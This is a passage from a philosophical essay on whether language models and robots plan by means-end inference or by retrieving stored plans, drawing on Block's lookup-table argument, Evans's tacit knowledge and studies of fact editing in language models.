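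In one of their tasks, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an." The answer should be "an," because the next word is "accountant." The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a," while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

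The "an" is a little like a precondition, since the model has to write it before "accountant" will fit. But a stored link between the two words would be enough to produce it. Haiku's second line has a similar explanation. Once "rabbit" is active, it could bring up a familiar kind of phrase that ends in "rabbit," and once "rabbit" is suppressed, "habit" could bring up one that ends in "habit." This store of phrases listed by their endings would be much like the robot's cabinet of plans listed by goal, and it would meet both of Nainani and colleagues' criteria.

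A model can choose a later word in advance without means-end inference. In Sokoban, researchers found the connections that represent what a push does and observed the network using them to build a route. Comparable evidence for a poem would have to show how the model works backward from its chosen rhyme to the words that lead up to it.

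## A table of every answer and a language of a hundred sentences

A large enough store could pass any of the tests so far. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined the extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a person could type to it in an hour.

### A machine that only looks things up

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. The definition grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or ask easy questions, so Block first improved the definition. In his version, to be intelligent is to be able to reply sensibly to any series of typed remarks. He then argued against it:

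1. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
2. A huge team could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might do it by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
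4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster," since all it does is match and copy.
6. Being able to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

The fifth step is the most open to dispute. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. His games look brilliant until we learn how he does it. Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, rather than merely displaying its makers' intelligence, and so might Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against him that the table machine's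 linguistic behavior, not the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Planning is a simpler case, because means-end inference is by definition a way of arriving at a plan. If a robot had a table listing a plan for every combination of situation and goal, it would succeed at every task in its world, including those with changed goals and blocked routes. Block's first three steps also apply here, since he extends them from typing to all behavior because senses can register only a finite number of differences. But the robot's table would contain nothing about what actions require or bring about, and the robot would combine nothing. So no pattern of success could define means-end inference.

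### How large the table would be

For Blocksworld, we can count the entries. To arrange n blocks in k towers, line the blocks up in any of n! orders and cut the line at k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. The position of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of towers gives

arrangements = Σₖ (n!/k!) · C(n − 1, k − 1),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. Three blocks have 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 arrangements, and ten have 58,941,091. If any arrangement can be the start and any can be the goal, the table for ten blocks needs 58,941,091² entries, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

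Each entry only has to give the next block to move and where to put it, because the robot can consult the table again after every move. Ten blocks allow 100 such moves, so each entry fits in 8 bits. The last column below assumes a storage density of a terabit per cubic centimeter, which Shieber (2014) treats as fairly reasonable in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal | Size of the table |
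|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 501 | 251,001 | A speck |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 28 liters |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | About 900 Earths |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6 × 10³²⁸ | Far larger than the observable universe |

An engineer could build the ten-block table, which would fit in a suitcase, but it would cover only one set of rules. If an experimenter could switch each of twenty rules on or off, the table would have to be about a million (2²⁰) times as large. No exact table can explain how language models solve Blocksworld problems with several hundred blocks.

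Shieber makes a similar calculation for conversation. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so t seconds of it could go in roughly 2^(16.7t) different ways. A machine that can store N bits therefore runs out of replies after about

t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first assumes that the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atom. It could then store enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as wide adds only 0.6 seconds, because each further second of conversation needs about 100,000 times as much storage. Signals also take time to cross the store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimeter, could handle 5.6 seconds of conversation.

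### Possible in logic and possible in fact

Block expected the objection that his machine would be too big. By his rough estimate, an hour-long test allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly, nothing could have that ability and lack intelligence, even in a universe with different physics, so one coherent description of an exception would refute the definition. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, where all the strings could fit in a space the size of a head.

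McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a response by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They point out that Turing never offered a definition, and that he only needed it to be true in the actual world that a machine which does well in his test thinks.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that two people would exchange at most, say, 10²⁰ bits before one of them concluded that the other was conscious, so a finite table could contain every reply. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass the Turing test therefore has to argue about resources, for example that any program able to pass would need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson sees little prospect of proving such a claim.

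Other writers have used the same distinction to answer arguments like Block's. They accept that the giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a program would need concepts and methods of reasoning to be small enough to exist. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that whether a system has a mind depends on how efficient it is.

Block and his critics can both be right, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, while an experimenter only has to explain the system she is testing. She wants to know P(pass | retrieval), the probability that the system would pass her test if it were retrieving stored plans. A table the size of 900 Earths adds nothing to that probability because it could not fit inside her robot, so she only needs to consider stores that could.

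Block also suggested ways to make his machine smaller. The judge could use Basic English, which has 850 words, or the machine could store the shared openings of conversations only once. The machine could also change the subject and complain about the test, as bored people do. McDermott replies that the table would still need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, and that no known set of tricks reduces that number much. He thinks anyone who found a way to shrink it substantially would have solved hard problems in AI.

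### When a small table becomes a procedure

McDermott discusses a trick for handling a judge who gives a name and later asks the machine to repeat it. An exact table needs a separate branch for every possible name, such as "Pradeep" or "Fred," but a program that saves the name in one memory location needs only one. Such a program does slightly more than look things up, so compressing a table can change how the system works.

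Levesque (2009) argues in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that enough compression turns lookup into the ability it imitates. He imagines a person who can't add, in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list.

Book A gives the sum for every possible list of numbers. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. Book B would fit in a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits and four short procedures for carrying and building up the answer. Levesque thinks that someone who had memorized Book A would only be looking up sums, while someone who had memorized Book B would be adding.

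Book B also contains a table, so using one can't be what makes the difference. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, give the example of a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by recalling that 8 times 7 is 56 and working out the rest. With Levesque's Book C, a person adds the list one number at a time, looking up the sum of two ten-digit numbers at each step. Levesque counts even this as addition, in an unusual number system with ten billion digits. He distinguishes Books B and C from Book A because they need only small changes to handle longer lists, whereas Book A has no way to go beyond its last page.

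Levesque concludes that once a table of sums is too large to exist, the person has to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces. He argues that any procedure that does this for all numbers is a form of addition. The argument does not work as well for planning. A robot could replace the 10⁴¹ entries for twenty blocks with the usual method of unstacking everything first. That method works for any number of blocks, so it is a procedure by Levesque's standard, but a simple policy can follow it. The size of the problem therefore rules out an exact table but not a compact policy.

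Changing the rules, for instance by limiting the space on the table, makes a compact policy less plausible. A robot that handled any combination of twenty rule changes would need about a million methods, unless some methods worked under many sets of rules or the robot could work out what to do from the rules themselves.

McDermott also considers the reverse, turning a procedure into a table. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha so accurately that we should call it intelligent. Compilers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, or writing out its repetitions one after another. Since the test lasts an hour, one could in principle unroll the whole program into a giant set of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. Every step is mechanical and leaves the behavior unchanged. McDermott asks at what point the program would stop being intelligent. He sees no plausible answer and concludes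 that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent too.

The two ends differ even though no sharp line separates them. A planning program can contain one statement of what unlocking a door does and use it for every plan that includes a locked door. Unrolling the program into a table works out all those plans in advance and stores them as millions of separate entries. If the locks change, a programmer can correct the program with one edit, but would have to find and correct every affected entry in the table.

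### Two speakers of one small language

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a similar difference using a language of a hundred sentences. It has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O, and every sentence combines one name with one predicate. The name a refers to John and b to Harry. F means "is bald" and G means "is happy," so Fa means that John is bald.

One speaker knows a rule for each of the twenty words and a general rule for combining a name with a predicate. Another speaker has memorized what each of the hundred sentences means. Both understand the same sentences in the same way. The first speaker's rules are a small example of a theory of meaning. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes such a theory as containing finitely many axioms about the meanings of a language's basic expressions.

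Speakers of real languages can't usually state such rules, so philosophers ask what it would be to know them tacitly. Evans proposed that tacit knowledge is a set of dispositions, one for each word. By a disposition he meant a real state of the speaker that helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing the word. Martin Davies developed the idea in 1987, requiring the causes inside the speaker to have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. If the theory uses one axiom about *a* to derive the meanings of ten sentences, a single state must help produce the speaker's understanding of all ten.

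The two speakers should then differ in three ways:

- **Learning.** Ten well-chosen sentences contain all twenty words. A speaker who learns rules could work out the other ninety sentences from these, if she knows which words are names. A speaker who learns a list has to learn the other ninety one by one.
- **Loss.** If an injury destroys the first speaker's rule for a, she stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it. An injury that destroys one item on the second speaker's list costs him one sentence.
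- **Revision.** Suppose the speakers find out from one sentence that a now refers to Jack. The first speaker changes her understanding of all ten sentences with a at once. The second changes only the one he heard.

Losing all ten sentences that share a word can be striking evidence against a memorized list. If someone with a list forgot ten of the hundred sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is 20 in 17.3 trillion, or about one in 870 billion. But injuries are not random, and if the list is arranged by name, damage to one part of it could remove all the sentences about John together. Revision is less open to this problem, because storing sentences near each other does not explain why they would all change in the right way.

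One of Crispin Wright's objections to Evans's account is that it is unclear why we should call the state behind the ten sentences knowledge. The pattern of loss and revision is evidence of a common cause, but a neurologist might describe that cause without mentioning John or what any word refers to. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of what speakers know, but it matters less for means-end inference, where the question is whether one store of information about an action contributes to every plan that uses the action. If the action's effects change and the robot changes its plans to suit, that is good evidence that the state carries information about those effects.

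Evans did not think this kind of tacit knowledge was belief. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, protect a friend or kill an enemy. A speaker's tacit knowledge about the name "a" helps only with understanding sentences. Means-end inference needs information that can serve many goals, so a revision test for planning has to vary the goals.

### Changing what one action does

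Suppose the robot with the locked storeroom can also put a key down, and one key fits two storerooms. The key has always stayed in the lock after the robot unlocked a door. The experimenter now replaces both locks so that the key comes back out and stays in the gripper. She lets the robot unlock one door, with no parcel in the building, so that it can notice the difference. Then she resets everything and gives the robot one of four goals:

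| Goal | Plan with the old locks | Plan with the new locks |
|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | Take key, unlock door | The same |
| Robot in storeroom | Take key, unlock door, enter storeroom | The same |
| Parcel in hall | Take key, unlock door, enter storeroom, pick up parcel, carry parcel out | Take key, unlock door, put down key, enter storeroom, pick up parcel, carry parcel out |
| Both storerooms unlocked | Impossible, because the key stays in the first lock | Take key, unlock first door, unlock second door |

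Only one effect of one action has changed. If the robot works out its plans from that effect, it should get all four right before more practice. A robot with a separate list for each goal would enter the storeroom with the key still in its gripper and be unable to pick up the parcel. A robot that uses a successor representation would have similar trouble.

The plans that should stay the same are as important as the ones that should change. Suppose all the robot's stored plans share one routine for unlocking doors, and the robot adds "put down key" to the end of that routine. The robot will deliver the parcel, but it will also put the key down for no reason when it only has to unlock a door. It would have to pick the key up again to unlock both storerooms.

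A store of this kind could pass the test if the experimenter only changed which key fits. Every stored plan might get the key's name from one memory location, like the one for Pradeep's name, so the robot could correct all its plans by changing that name. The experimenter should instead choose a change that alters which steps a plan needs.

The fourth goal is the hardest for the retrieval account, because the robot has no old plan to correct. This goal also helps address a gap in Evans's account, which has a disposition for each word but none for the rule for combining words. A system might likewise store each fact about its actions only once and still be unable to combine those facts. Correcting an old plan is only weak evidence that the system can combine them, but finding a plan for a goal that used to be impossible is much better evidence.

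### Whether this is still a behavioral test

A complete record of what the robot did under the old locks would not show how it would respond to new ones, so the experimenter has to change the locks and observe the robot before and after. She also has to know what it has practiced, because a robot that has trained with both kinds of lock could switch between two sets of plans. I would still call this a behavioral test, because she only controls what the robot encounters and watches what it does.

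It would not expose Block's machine, however, because his table has an entry for each possible whole conversation, including those in which the machine is told that the locks have changed and replies sensibly. A planning table could likewise have an entry for every history the robot might have. Learning and revision can therefore distinguish means-end inference from stores that could exist, but not from every store that is logically possible.

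An experimenter could expose even Block's machine only by changing a stored item directly. Altering one reply in the table would change only the conversations that reached it, whereas altering a planner's one statement about unlocking doors could change every plan that depended on it. She would still look for the result in behavior, but she would have to open the machine and know which part to alter. The Sokoban researchers did something like this when they strengthened the connections that extend routes.

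### Edited facts in language models

Researchers can make a similar change to a language model by adjusting a few of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method to edit single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested in 2023 whether such edits also change other answers that depend on the edited fact. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. The edited models often gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but they usually failed when a question required combining it with another fact. Roi Cohen and colleagues found similar failures with several editing methods, and got the best results by leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt.

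The edited models seem to resemble the speaker with the list, but the way they were edited may explain this. If the edit only attached a new answer to certain wordings, the original fact could still be in the model, and the experimenter would not have made the revision she intended. If the model keeps several copies of the fact and the edit changed one of them, the failure is better evidence of list-like storage.

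Ordinary training avoids part of this problem, because no experimenter has to choose which weights to alter. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts that named a person first and then gave a description. The models could not reliably name the person when given only the description. Real facts produced a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. These models seem to have stored facts in a form that worked much better for one kind of question than for another. They are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

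None of these experiments asked for plans, but the same method could test planning. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on descriptions of the old locks and another on descriptions of the new ones, without including any plans. She would then ask both copies for plans for many goals, without describing the locks in the prompt. If the second copy's plans differed from the first's only where the new locks affect them, it would be hard to explain the result by a separate stored plan for each goal.

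If the second copy failed, she could add the description to the prompt and ask again. If it then succeeded, it could evidently use the fact when the prompt included it, so the earlier failure would lie in how it had stored or recalled the fact.
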